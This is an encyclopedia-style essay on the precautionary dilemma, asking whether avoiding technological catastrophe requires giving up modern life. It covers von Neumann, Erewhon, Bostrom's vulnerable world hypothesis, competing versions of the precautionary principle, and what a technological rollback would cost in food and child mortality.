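# Precaution about powerful technology: can catastrophe be avoided without giving up modern life?

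## What is the dilemma?

The precautionary dilemma is a problem in ethics and the theory of risk about how cautious a society should be with powerful technology. Anyone who wants to prevent a disaster on the scale of civilisation has a reason to restrict whatever could help to cause one, but that includes many things people rely on. Electricity runs hospitals as well as the plants that enrich uranium for bombs. Biologists who study how viruses spread in order to make vaccines learn things that would help someone else make a virus spread faster. A society that restricted everything of this sort would have very little of modern life left, but one that didn't would seem to accept some chance of the disaster.

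Set out in steps, the argument is short:

1. Any sufficiently powerful technology might lead to a catastrophe.
2. To take precautions is to restrict whatever might lead to a catastrophe.
3. Nobody can keep dangerous technology apart from the rest for long.
4. So people who take precautions have to give up modern technology, and people who refuse to give it up have to accept the risk.

The dilemma depends on the claim that dangerous technology and the rest come as a package. If they could be separated, a cautious society could restrict the dangerous things and keep everything else. Three later sections bear on that claim: "What do the Amish restrict, and could everyone live by their method?", "Can the most dangerous technologies be banned one at a time?" and "Can protective technologies be developed before dangerous ones?" "Can each powerful technology be tested before it is allowed?" covers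 whether trials could clear some powerful technologies of suspicion, which would weaken the opening premise. Whether precaution means restricting everything suspicious depends on which version of the precautionary principle one holds, and "Does precaution, applied consistently, forbid every technology?" explains how the versions differ.

The conclusion also assumes, without stating it, that giving up modern technology would make people safer. The sections "Would giving up modern technology make humanity safer?" and "Would stopping at today's technology make humanity safer?" examine this assumption. The section "What would enforcing a restriction require?" covers whether anyone could carry out such a policy.

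### How bad a disaster, and how much restriction

In this discussion, a catastrophe is a disaster on the scale of civilisation, such as the death of a large share of humanity, with extinction as the extreme case. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), defines a closely related term, "civilizational devastation", as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or as a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. At today's population, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion people. That is a much larger share than the Second World War killed, which was something like 3 per cent of the people then alive, but still far short of extinction.

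An existential catastrophe is worse. It means human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. Bostrom thinks that one way of escaping the dilemma, a complete and lasting halt to invention, would be an existential catastrophe of the second kind. He calls this outcome permanent stagnation.

Pre-modern living means life without industrial energy, synthetic fertiliser, modern medicine or electronics. People who warn that precaution leads there often cite the Amish, a North American Christian community wary of technology. In September 2020, for example, President Macron said that critics of 5G networks would prefer "the Amish model" and a return to the oil lamp, according to AFP's *French President Macron defends 5G technology* (2020). Dalmont (2020) objected in *How 5G can help restore our sovereignty* that this was a simplification. Others cite the Amish as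 a model because their churches choose deliberately which technologies to adopt.

"Giving up technology" can mean three different policies. A rollback gives up technology that already exists. A freeze keeps existing technology but stops further development. Selective restriction bans or limits some technologies and leaves the rest alone, as when a government outlaws one cheap method of enriching uranium but keeps its power grid. The conclusion of the numbered argument is a rollback, but much of the evidence people offer for it, such as that in the best-known essay on the subject, supports a freeze at most.

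### Von Neumann and the lions and lambs

In 1955 *Fortune* magazine asked prominent Americans to imagine their country in 1980. Most of the responses were cheerful, as The Free Press recounts. The exception was *Can we survive technology?* by John von Neumann (1955). Von Neumann was a mathematician, a founder of game theory and a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, and one of his computers had played a key role in building the hydrogen bomb.

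Von Neumann argued that for two centuries industry had made energy cheaper and control and communication faster. Because human reaction times and habits set the pace of work, people mostly used the extra speed to do bigger jobs in the same time, over a wider area. As long as there was more territory to expand into, and small political units could merge into larger ones, this expansion absorbed the shocks of technological change. By the middle of the twentieth century, the size of the planet was beginning to limit it. He thought existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been in a war fought with the weapons of 1900.

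Even technology invented for good purposes can be dangerous. His favourite example was control of the climate. Dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa stayed in the stratosphere for about three years, and he estimated that if it had stayed for fifteen, it might have cooled the world by six degrees Fahrenheit. People could deliberately change the climate on that scale, perhaps by spreading a thin coloured layer over ice fields to melt them, for about what it had cost to build the railways. But the knowledge needed to improve the climate would also be enough to wreck a rival's. He thought that, in general, the more useful a technique could be, the more it could destabilise, and he concluded that the danger of technological power is "intrinsic".

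Von Neumann called the obvious reply, banning the worst techniques, a pseudosolution for several distinct reasons.

- The branches of technology, and the sciences under them, depend on one another so closely that holding any one of them back for good would eventually take "a total elimination of all technological progress".
- In everyday practice, useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". Officials who tried to keep military science secret from open science succeeded for perhaps half a decade at a time. He guessed that a division into useful and harmful subjects would dissolve within ten years.
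- A ban would have to last, and it would have to be worldwide, since a country that cheated would gain a military advantage. An authority able to enforce it would be so powerful and so perfect that its existence would mean the world had already solved its international problems.
- Prohibition goes against the whole spirit of the industrial age. He thought people would accept it only after the disasters they feared had already happened. He rated this reason the most important.

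The first two reasons make up the inseparability claim, and he states them more confidently than the evidence warrants. The half-decade figure is about secrets. Leaked knowledge cannot be made secret again, but a government can know how to make a weapon and still not make it. The other two reasons are political, and they count as heavily against a general halt as against a ban on one thing. He was therefore arguing that nothing less than a general halt would work and that nobody would agree to one, rather than recommending it.

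He also wrote of ending technological *progress*, a freeze that would have left the bombs and power stations of 1955 in place. His argument supports a rollback only if one adds the premise that existing technology is enough for a catastrophe. That isn't hard to believe in a world with nuclear arsenals, but he didn't argue for it.

He most wanted an end to war as an instrument of national policy, but he doubted that this would come, because the revulsion at war after the First World War had not survived the next serious crisis. The alternative was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", made from day to day or year to year by people with patience, flexibility and intelligence. He was no more specific because technological change transforms politics in ways nobody can foresee, and most early guesses about it turn out wrong, as his own did. He suggested that energy might be free within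 a few decades and expected large-scale intervention in the climate on a similar timescale, but neither happened.

The essay's final reassurance is that the human species has faced similar tests before and come through. That is hard to reconcile with its opening argument that earlier generations had room to expand and the present one does not.

### Erewhon and the washerwomen's mangle

More than eighty years earlier, the English novelist Samuel Butler had imagined a country that gave up its machines, which von Neumann thought no country would do. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Butler had described machines as a kind of "mechanical life" with a bearing on the future of the human race. He built the idea into his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator comes across an isolated people with handsome towns, good farms and no modern machinery.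 The narrator travels along a road that used to be a railway, and the authorities who examine him hold his watch against him.

He learns the reason gradually. In the ninth chapter of Project Gutenberg's text of the novel, his hosts explain that about four centuries earlier (five in a later chapter), a learned professor wrote a book to prove that machines would one day supplant humanity. The professor feared the speed at which machines were changing, rather than any existing machine. He convinced his readers, who destroyed every machine that had not been in use for more than 271 years and outlawed all further invention. In this report's terms, they combined a rollback to a cut-off date with a freeze.

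Standard Ebooks' *The Machines*, the last of the chapters on the subject, explains how the figure of 271 years was chosen. The professor would have preferred to destroy five hundred years' worth of improvements, but he compromised and asked for three hundred. The parties then argued for several years over a kind of mangle, a device for pressing laundry, that washerwomen were fond of. They finally ruled it dangerous and settled on 271 years, which was just long enough to include it.

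The cutoff date came from a quarrel about a mangle, a laundry appliance, rather than from any theory of which machines were dangerous. Age is also a poor guide to danger. The Erewhonians had to give up the mangle, but they still shoot birds with crossbows. The professor had seen this problem and made it part of his case. "Who can draw any line?" he wrote about where consciousness begins, and he observed that an eggshell is as much a device for holding an egg as an egg-cup is. His one serious critic argued that machines are really spare limbs, because a spade lengthens the forearm and a notebook holds part of the memory. In his view, people who destroy machines are cutting into themselves.

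Butler's narrator says that civil war followed the decision and reportedly halved the population, and that the side that hated machines invented new weapons to win it. Some machinery survived only because Erewhon's Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion stopped the victors from following their principle to its logical end. A satire proves nothing about what an actual society would do, but this one does show that "give up dangerous technology" isn't yet a policy, because somebody still has to decide whether that includes machines like the mangle.

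### The urn of inventions

Bostrom instead compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible invention or idea. People have drawn a great many so far. Most were white, meaning beneficial, and some were shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back, because no one knows how to un-invent something.

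Even a small risk per invention adds up over many inventions. Suppose each draw had one chance in a thousand of being black, a made-up figure, since nobody knows the real one. The chance of getting through a thousand draws safely would be 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. After five thousand draws it would be under 1 per cent. A long run of harmless draws does seem to be some evidence that black balls are rare. That evidence is weakest for extinction, which would leave nobody to record the bad draw. It is stronger for Bostrom's own threshold, since plenty of people would be left to notice a loss of 15 per cent of the population.

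The vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's fuller version, people who keep developing technology will sooner or later gain abilities that make a civilisation-wide disaster extremely likely, unless they have first moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By that condition he means roughly the world as it is, where states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something terrible, no dependable mechanism solves global problems, and motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He distinguishes several types of vulnerability and looks mainly to policing and global governance for a remedy. He calls the hypothesis an open question, but adds that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

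The hypothesis is weaker than the premise that *any* powerful technology might lead to catastrophe, because one black ball in a million is enough to make it true. People move from the hypothesis to the premise because they don't know which balls are black. The physicist Michael Nielsen, for example, worries in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) about "recipes for ruin": simple, cheap instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. No one knows of such a recipe today. But Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off, and Nielsen concludes that deeper understanding can reveal destructive possibilities almost nobody suspected. He expects that people will probably find recipes for ruin one day if discovery continues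 under present institutions. He says this is an opinion he does not argue for in detail, and that people's views on it seem to follow the intuitions of their field. He adds that he would probably leave the problem to later generations if he did not expect artificial superintelligence to speed up such discoveries.

How much of modern life people would have to give up to guard against a black ball depends on the materials needed to make it. Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. In that world, the inseparability claim would be almost literally true. Even in the scenario Bostrom labels optimistic, governments would have to confiscate glass and batteries, and people would abandon the cities. In the actual world, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, so governments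 can guard these materials without confiscating everyday ones. The two cases suggest that inseparability varies with the physics of each technology, whereas von Neumann treated it as a general feature of technology.

Bostrom concedes that the plain urn is too simple and suggests two changes. The balls might differ in texture in ways that hint at their colour, so inventors could sometimes recognise a dangerous idea before drawing it. Elastic strings might also join some balls to others, so that drawing one pulls out several more. The numbered argument would be hard to reject if there were strings everywhere and no texture. More texture and fewer strings would leave more room for selective restriction.

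## Does precaution, applied consistently, forbid every technology?

The precautionary principle has twenty or more definitions, not all of them compatible, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) in *Precautions & nature*. Some would forbid almost everything and others nothing, so whether caution leads to pre-modern living depends on which one a society adopts. The second step of the dilemma treats precaution as a single rule that restricts whatever might lead to a catastrophe.

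### What a precautionary principle contains

*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) explains that the philosopher Neil Manson found the same structure in every version of the principle. Each has a damage condition, which specifies which harms count, a knowledge condition, which specifies how much evidence must connect an activity with such a harm, and a remedy, which specifies what to do when both conditions hold. "If laboratory evidence suggests that a pesticide kills bees, the maker must print a warning" has this structure, and so does "if a machine could conceivably end civilisation, nobody may build it", but the pesticide rule clearly wouldn't require anyone to give up modern life.

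The dilemma's version of precaution restricts a technology if there is even a bare possibility that it will cause a catastrophe. Manson calls a rule that combines catastrophic damage with mere possibility the "catastrophe principle".

The governments that adopted the Rio Declaration in 1992 agreed to a much weaker principle. If an activity threatens serious or irreversible damage, a government may not put off cost-effective measures merely because the science is uncertain. This takes away one excuse for doing nothing and requires very little else. Turner and Hartzell point out that someone who takes no precautions still complies, so long as they don't give scientific uncertainty as their reason. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk* identifies a flaw in the wording: since nobody ever has full scientific certainty, the principle appears to be relevant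 to everything.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) calls weak versions of this kind a truism, though a useful one. He cites a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until it was certain to be a problem.

A group of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists went further at a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. Their version requires precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. How strict this is depends on the standard of proof. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, critics often assume that innovators would have to prove safety with absolute certainty, which nobody can do, while defenders have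 a lower threshold in mind. Moving the burden also changes companies' incentives to investigate, because a firm whose product counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise has a reason not to look for hazards.

The law professor Richard Stewart, whose list Sunstein reproduces, sorted versions of the precautionary principle by what regulators do. They may act despite uncertainty, keep a margin of safety below the level at which harm appears, require the best available technology, or prohibit an activity until its proponents show that it poses "no appreciable risk". Only the prohibitory version comes close to the dilemma's second step.

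### The paralysis objection

Sunstein takes strong versions of the precautionary principle to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The risk must meet a low threshold of scientific plausibility, so one person's unfounded warning isn't enough. He argues that this rule also forbids regulation, because regulation creates risks too. This objection differs from the common complaint that strong versions cost too much.

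Many of his examples come from ordinary policy. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. Long trials protect some patients from bad drugs but delay good drugs for others. A strict limit on arsenic in tap water may cost so much that water companies close, leaving people to drink from private wells that contain more arsenic.

Manson makes a parallel argument about catastrophes, by analogy with Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that the possibility of eternal punishment was reason enough to believe in God. His critics replied that there could be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. In the same way, Manson says, it is always possible that a precaution will itself cause a catastrophe.

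Suppose biologists develop a cheap method of building any virus from its published genetic sequence. Vaccine makers could use it to respond to a new disease within weeks, and a murderous group could use it to start a pandemic. A strong precautionary principle would ban the method if it is scientifically plausible that it could lead to a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions.

- If the government permits the method, an engineered pandemic is plausible, so the principle forbids permission.
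- If the government bans it, a natural pandemic might arrive and a vaccine might come a year too late. That is plausible as well, so the principle forbids the ban.
- If the government licenses a few laboratories, it reduces both dangers and removes neither, so the principle forbids licensing.

In an invented example, permitting the method might add a 2 in 1,000 chance of an engineered catastrophe over ten years, while banning it might add a 5 in 1,000 chance of a natural one that a quick vaccine would have stopped. Anyone comparing these figures would permit the method, and would ban it if the figures were reversed. Someone following the strong principle can't use the figures, because both dangers pass its plausibility test and the rule has no other way to distinguish them.

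Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle is popular because people look at only part of the problem. They mind losses more than missed gains, they think of nature as benign, and they worry about whichever danger comes most easily to mind. Someone who has just read about a laboratory accident will probably think of an engineered virus and forget that restricting research could delay a vaccine.

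Some defenders of the precautionary principle think Sunstein is attacking a straw man. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their reply that most real formulations apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of regulating and of not regulating are rarely equal. That seems fair for many pesticides. It helps less with catastrophes, where both regulating and not regulating may carry severe dangers. Sunstein's objection also doesn't require the two risks to be equal, only that both be large enough to trigger the rule.

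But if the objection succeeds, it also weakens the dilemma. If precaution forbids giving up electricity as firmly as it forbids keeping it, it gives us no reason to give it up. Anyone who argues that precaution requires pre-modern living needs a version of it that can favour one option over the other.

The philosopher Martin Peterson went further than Sunstein, claiming in 2006 to have proved that every serious version of the principle conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* disputes three of his premises. One is, roughly, that people can always trade the odds of a fatal outcome against the odds of lesser ones, but many who worry about extinction would refuse that trade.

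### Maximin, when there is little to lose

Maximin is a rule for choosing without probabilities by taking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. An example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how easily the rule can look silly. One option yields 7 or 6 points, depending on how things turn out, and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is 1 point better, even though the second's best outcome is 8 points better.

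The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls:

- Nobody knows the probabilities, or what people know about them is very insecure.
- The people deciding care little about anything they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- All the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

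Buying insurance is his everyday example. The premium is a small loss, and going without cover might mean ruin.

The virus-building method doesn't meet these conditions. Banning it wouldn't guarantee an acceptable minimum, because people would still be exposed to natural pandemics, and they care a great deal about the vaccines they would lose. A general rollback is even further from meeting the conditions, since few people regard medicine and plentiful food as extras they could do without. Gardiner's rule could support giving up a technology with a terrible worst case and minor benefits, but not giving up technology as such.

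Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the conditions make the choice too easy. Almost any sensible rule will recommend a cheap measure that is certain to prevent a disaster, so we learn little from their agreement about what to do when precautions are expensive or might fail. Other rules could also be called precautionary. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail, and would harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death is scored at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5, the worst case is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so maximin favors leaving the lake alone. Minimax regret favors treatment, because it minimizes the largest possible regret, which is the gap between a result and the best one achievable in the same circumstances. That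 gap is at most 5 for treating the lake and 7 for leaving it. Steel concludes from such conflicts that the precautionary principle can't simply be both rules.

The requirement that outcomes be realistic has caused less dispute. Hopster lists several names for it, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". But it is harder to apply. Admiral Leahy, an expert on explosives, would presumably have judged the atomic bomb unrealistic, for example.

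### Precautions that pass their own test

Ignoring threats below some fixed level of evidence is a natural repair, but Steel argues that it isn't enough, because the side effects of a precaution may also reach that level. The rule would then recommend both for and against the precaution.

Steel proposes a principle with adjustable parts. Under it, uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against serious threats. Within that limit, people can set the damage condition, the knowledge condition and the remedy to suit the case, provided the remedy is proportional to the threat. Proportionality requires consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle used to justify it does not also recommend against it, and efficient if it is the least costly of the precautions that pass this test. To find the right version, people first choose a safety target, then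 look for the least demanding knowledge condition that gives consistent advice.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to ban the virus-building method, and its aim is to prevent any pandemic from killing hundreds of millions of people. If a conceivable danger is enough to justify precaution, the government has a reason to ban the method, because someone could use it to engineer a pandemic, and a reason to permit it, because a ban could delay a vaccine against a natural one. Requiring a known mechanism doesn't settle the matter, because both dangers have one. If the government requires a precedent, only the natural pandemic qualifies, and there is no longer a case for a ban. Each of these standards that supports a ban also supports the objection to it.

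A milder remedy might pass, such as requiring suppliers to check the identity of anyone who orders the sequence of a dangerous virus. There is no obvious mechanism by which a short identity check would cost hundreds of millions of lives, even though someone could imagine a delayed order doing so. If the knowledge condition requires a known mechanism, the government could consistently require the check.

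A general rollback has the same problem as the ban. Any version of the precautionary principle broad enough to condemn every powerful technology would probably also condemn the rollback, because suddenly losing fertiliser, vaccines and clean water could plausibly kill people on a civilisational scale. A freeze is harder to judge because its dangers would come more slowly. Steel gives preventive war as an example of a precaution that may fail the consistency test. If no version of the principle could consistently recommend the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the principle cannot justify it.

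Steel also replies to people who think regulators have already been too cautious. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reviewed well-known cases of supposedly excessive precaution and found that governments had often imposed no regulation, or only something mild, such as the American warning label on saccharin. Long delays in responding to real hazards were the more common error. His cases show a bias in ordinary regulation, where one influential party gains now and the harm comes later, but not how a restriction on the scale of a rollback would work out.

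The method depends heavily on the first step, the choice of a safety target. If only extinction counts as damage, a rollback that starved billions but left survivors would not trigger the rule, so applying the principle consistently might support it. Efficiency would still favour any less drastic measure that reached the same target, but a determined pessimist could deny that one exists. Few people would accept this result, but consistency alone doesn't exclude it.

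### Reserving precaution for ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), the risk and probability writer Nassim Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read and colleagues argue that the principle should apply only where harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible, such as the extinction of humanity or of all life. In those cases, the innovator would have to show safety with near-certainty. In all others, people would weigh costs against benefits as usual.

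They model ruin on a gambler who loses everything and so can't keep playing to win it back. Because ruin is permanent, they treat its harm as infinite. Infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

They try to identify such risks by asking how damage spreads, without estimating probabilities. Some quantities never vary much. For example, nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. Others have fat tails, meaning that one case can outweigh all the rest combined, as when one person owns more than the poorest two billion. Harm behaves like body weight when accidents happen separately, but more like wealth when one failure sets off others, as in the 2008 financial crisis.

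Defenders of precaution can answer the charge of paralysis by distinguishing local dangers from those that could spread to everyone. Crossing the road is dangerous, but a pedestrian's death doesn't endanger everyone else. Read's *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* adds that staying at home for ever wouldn't be cautious either, because lack of exercise is dangerous too. He wants people to judge precaution "in the round". He also says they needn't consider every threat somebody can imagine, because any inquiry has to take a great deal for granted.

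Taleb and colleagues apply the principle to genetically modified crops but not to small amounts of nuclear power, which surprised people who expected the reverse. A reactor accident can do terrible damage, but the damage stays regional and specialists have studied the risks closely, so they would let governments decide about small amounts of nuclear energy by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They would apply the principle if nuclear power grew large enough to threaten more than one region. Engineered crops can breed with wild plants, after which nobody can recall the new genes. These crops also reach almost everyone's food. By 2014, nearly 90 per cent of American maize and 94 per cent of American soybeans were genetically modified. Traditional breeders change plants gradually and in many places, so a harmful variety usually dies out before it spreads far, whereas a company can plant one engineered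 variety across continents within a few years.

Supporters of the crops say that farmers have always altered plants, that potatoes and tomatoes crossed the Atlantic without ecological disaster, and that poor countries need the food. Sunstein had already used golden rice, a variety engineered to supply vitamin A, as an example where prohibition might lead to many deaths. In the paper, Taleb and colleagues answer that potatoes had a long history of local selection, that surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't make the next one safe, and that vitamin supplements and better farm policy could do what golden rice is meant to achieve.

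These answers don't establish that engineered crops belong in the class of ruinous risks. A gene has to spread to do global harm, but it can spread everywhere and do little or none. The paper describes how the crops might spread and how regulators might miss something, but not how this could end civilisation. By 2026 farmers had grown such crops commercially for about thirty years. Taleb and colleagues would say that this proves little about a rare disaster. They would be right if the chance were one in a million, but the record is better evidence against a large chance.

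They exempt vaccination because they see no systemic risk in it. This is a little odd, since a mass vaccination campaign also puts one engineered product into billions of people. Perhaps their reason is that most vaccines, unlike plants, don't reproduce, though the live oral polio vaccine can pass from person to person.

Treating ruin as infinitely bad is a bigger problem for the paper than the crops are. If any chance of ruin is infinitely bad, then a ban on building viruses is infinitely bad too, because it leaves some chance of a natural plague that a vaccine would have stopped. Both options then have infinite expected harm, so the calculation can't rank one above the other, and Manson's objection applies again. The paper avoids this in practice by treating some risks as "practically of probability zero", because the Earth has survived trillions of small natural variations, and by preferring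 to remove a dangerous activity rather than add a new safeguard. So even the ruin version relies on a threshold below which risks are negligible, and somebody has to set it.

### How small risks add up

If each of *n* technologies has a chance *p* of causing ruin, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Here are some values:

| Chance of ruin from each technology | 100 technologies | 1,000 technologies | 10,000 technologies |
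|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |

The top row uses the made-up figure from the urn of inventions. If each invention instead has a one-in-a-billion risk of ruin, a thousand of them together carry a one-in-a-million risk. Every technology carries some risk in both societies, but one society would be in desperate danger and the other could reasonably ignore the risk.

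A threshold of negligible risk is therefore defensible, but it has to depend on how many risks people intend to run. To keep the total risk from a thousand technologies below 1 per cent, each would have to carry a risk of about 1 in 100,000 or less. For ten thousand technologies, the limit would be about 1 in a million. A technology that stays in use also poses its risk again every year, so the number of exposures can be much larger than the number of technologies.

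Taleb and colleagues make the stronger claim that anyone who keeps taking a tiny chance of ruin will eventually be ruined. That is correct if the chance stays the same and the exposures never end. But if the risks shrink fast enough, the total chance of ruin stays below a limit short of 100 per cent. For example, if the first invention carries a 1 per cent risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the chance of ruin stays below 2 per cent, however many inventions follow. Whether people could make later technologies safer than earlier ones, or would find them more dangerous, is an empirical question.

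It also can't supply *p*. To be 95 per cent confident, from a clean record alone, that the risk per trial is below 1 in *n*, one needs about 3*n* harmless trials. A limit of 1 in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 harmless inventions, and a limit of 1 in a billion requires about three billion. Nobody has such a record, and a new technology has none.

People can sometimes judge a risk better by understanding how a technology works than by relying on trials. No one needs three billion trials to be confident that a new bicycle gear will not end civilisation, because it has no way to do so. That kind of confidence is much harder to get for a self-copying organism. The inventor probably understands it best but has a reason to give a low estimate of the risk, and the regulator usually has to rely on the inventor's data. Taleb and colleagues doubt that anyone can calculate such risks in a complex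 system. If they are right, a cautious government might do better to ask whether a technology copies itself, whether its effects can spread and whether anyone could undo them. The answers would be rough, but more people could check them.

### Never bet everything

The essayist Scott Alexander reached a similar view in 2023 from the theory of gambling. Suppose a coin comes up heads 60 per cent of the time, and a gambler can bet on heads at even odds. Betting everything on every toss gives the highest average result, about six times the starting money after ten tosses. But that average comes entirely from the 0.6 per cent of gamblers who win every toss, and the rest lose everything. The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, avoids this ruin by limiting each bet to a fraction of the money in hand. With a chance *p* of winning and a profit of *b* for each unit staked,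 the fraction is *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*, which is 20 per cent for this coin.

Alexander compared artificial intelligence with nuclear power. If humanity tried ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well or badly, some people would die in accidents and most would end up better off. If it tried ten technologies that each had an even chance of killing everyone, it would have one chance in 1,024 of surviving them all. He argued that a civilisation should take plenty of good bets but be very wary of staking everything on one.

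Alexander conceded that every technology carries some risk of destroying the world. Even the first vaccination had a minuscule chance of producing a pathogen that killed everybody, and he did not think people should have refused it. The Kelly criterion, however, rules out any chance of losing everything, no matter how small, because it maximises the average logarithm of the gambler's wealth, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Alexander was in effect adding a threshold of negligible risk, but his argument doesn't establish where to set it. Gamblers can also choose how much to stake. A society can sometimes do the same by trying a technology in one place first, but not if the technology can spread by itself, as a contagious virus does.

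The transhumanist philosopher Max More proposes the opposite rule, the proactionary principle, which starts from people's freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a restriction. More argues that regulators should judge risks by the available science rather than popular fear, count the benefits that a restriction would prevent, and keep measures proportionate to the likelihood and size of the harm.

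Moderate supporters of precaution would accept much of this. The European Commission's guidelines of 2000, as Sunstein describes them, also call for proportionate measures and for weighing the costs and benefits of both action and inaction. The disagreement is mostly about what to do when nobody knows the odds. In that case, More would let the innovator go ahead, which is reasonable when people can withdraw a product that turns out badly. This is harder to defend for the virus-building method, because a pandemic might be the first conclusive evidence that the method was too dangerous.

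## Would giving up modern technology make humanity safer?

A quick return to pre-modern living would kill billions of people, but it might also make human extinction less likely. Extinction means that everyone dies, and people with simple tools survived as a species for a very long time even though about half of their children died.

### What people would lose

Food would probably be the largest loss. Crops need nitrogen but can't use the nitrogen gas that makes up most of the air. In 1908 the German chemist Fritz Haber patented a way of combining it with hydrogen to make ammonia, and Carl Bosch then developed the process for industry. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman, 2008) estimates that fertiliser made this way fed 44 per cent of humanity in 2000 and 48 per cent in 2008. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* applies the 48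 per cent share to 2015, which gives 3.5 billion people. INED's *All countries*, a table of United Nations figures, puts the world population at 8.3 billion, and the same share of that would be about 4 billion.

Nobody can measure these shares directly. Erisman had to guess how much farm productivity would have risen without the extra nitrogen, and assumed 20 per cent between 1950 and 2000. In 2005 farmers used about 100 million tonnes of nitrogen from the process, but people ate only 17 million tonnes of it in crops, dairy and meat. A world that ate less meat and wasted less fertiliser could manage with less. But a full rollback would also take away tractors, powered pumps and refrigerated ships, so the figure of 4 billion could as easily be too low as too high.

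A sudden rollback could therefore kill about three times as many people as Bostrom's threshold for civilisational devastation.

A slow rollback might avoid the famine. Women now have 2.23 children on average, according to INED, and a population stays level at about 2.1. If the average fell to 1.5, each generation would be nearly 30 per cent smaller than the one before, and after two generations about half as many babies would be born each year. In principle people could then phase out fertiliser without starving anyone, but they would first have to live with the dangerous technologies for most of a century.

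Even a slow rollback of modern technology would kill a great many children. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) reports that about half of all children died before adulthood in nearly every past society for which researchers have evidence, from ancient Peru to imperial China. In Sweden between 1750 and 1780, the figure was 40 per cent, and the average across studies of hunter-gatherers is 48.8 per cent. Today the figure is about 4 per cent worldwide and 15 per cent in Niger, the country with the highest rate. The historical figures are probably too low, since small skeletons decay quickly and many record-keepers left out infants who died soon after birth.

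Evidence on life expectancy before industry is patchier. Researchers estimate it was 23 years for an Iron Age population on Mallorca, compared with 73.8 years for the world today. The estimate comes from one burial site, so it can't represent the whole pre-industrial world. Many deaths in childhood pulled the average down, so the figure doesn't mean that adults usually died at 23.

More children could die each year without modern technology, even if the population were smaller. Suppose that after a slow rollback of technology the world settled at one billion people, with a life expectancy between 23 and 30. Keeping the population level would take between 33 and 43 million births a year. If half of those children died in childhood, there would be roughly 17 to 22 million child deaths a year, compared with about 5 million in today's much larger population.

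These estimates may be too pessimistic, because people who gave up machines could still use their knowledge of germs. They could wash their hands, boil water and dig latrines away from wells, which most earlier societies had no particular reason to do. It is hard to know how much this would help. According to UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026), 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, many of them from premature birth, pneumonia or malaria, and boiling water doesn't cure any of these. WHO's *Child mortality (under 5 years)* attributes the roughly 60 per cent fall in the death rate since 1990 partly to wider immunisation.

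### How long people survived without it

*Homo sapiens* has never gone extinct, so its extinction risk can't be estimated by counting past cases. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) instead uses how long the species has survived. If the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving for *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*), so a high risk would make a long survival very improbable.

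Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten, so a higher risk than that is unlikely but not ruled out. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, gives a stricter limit.

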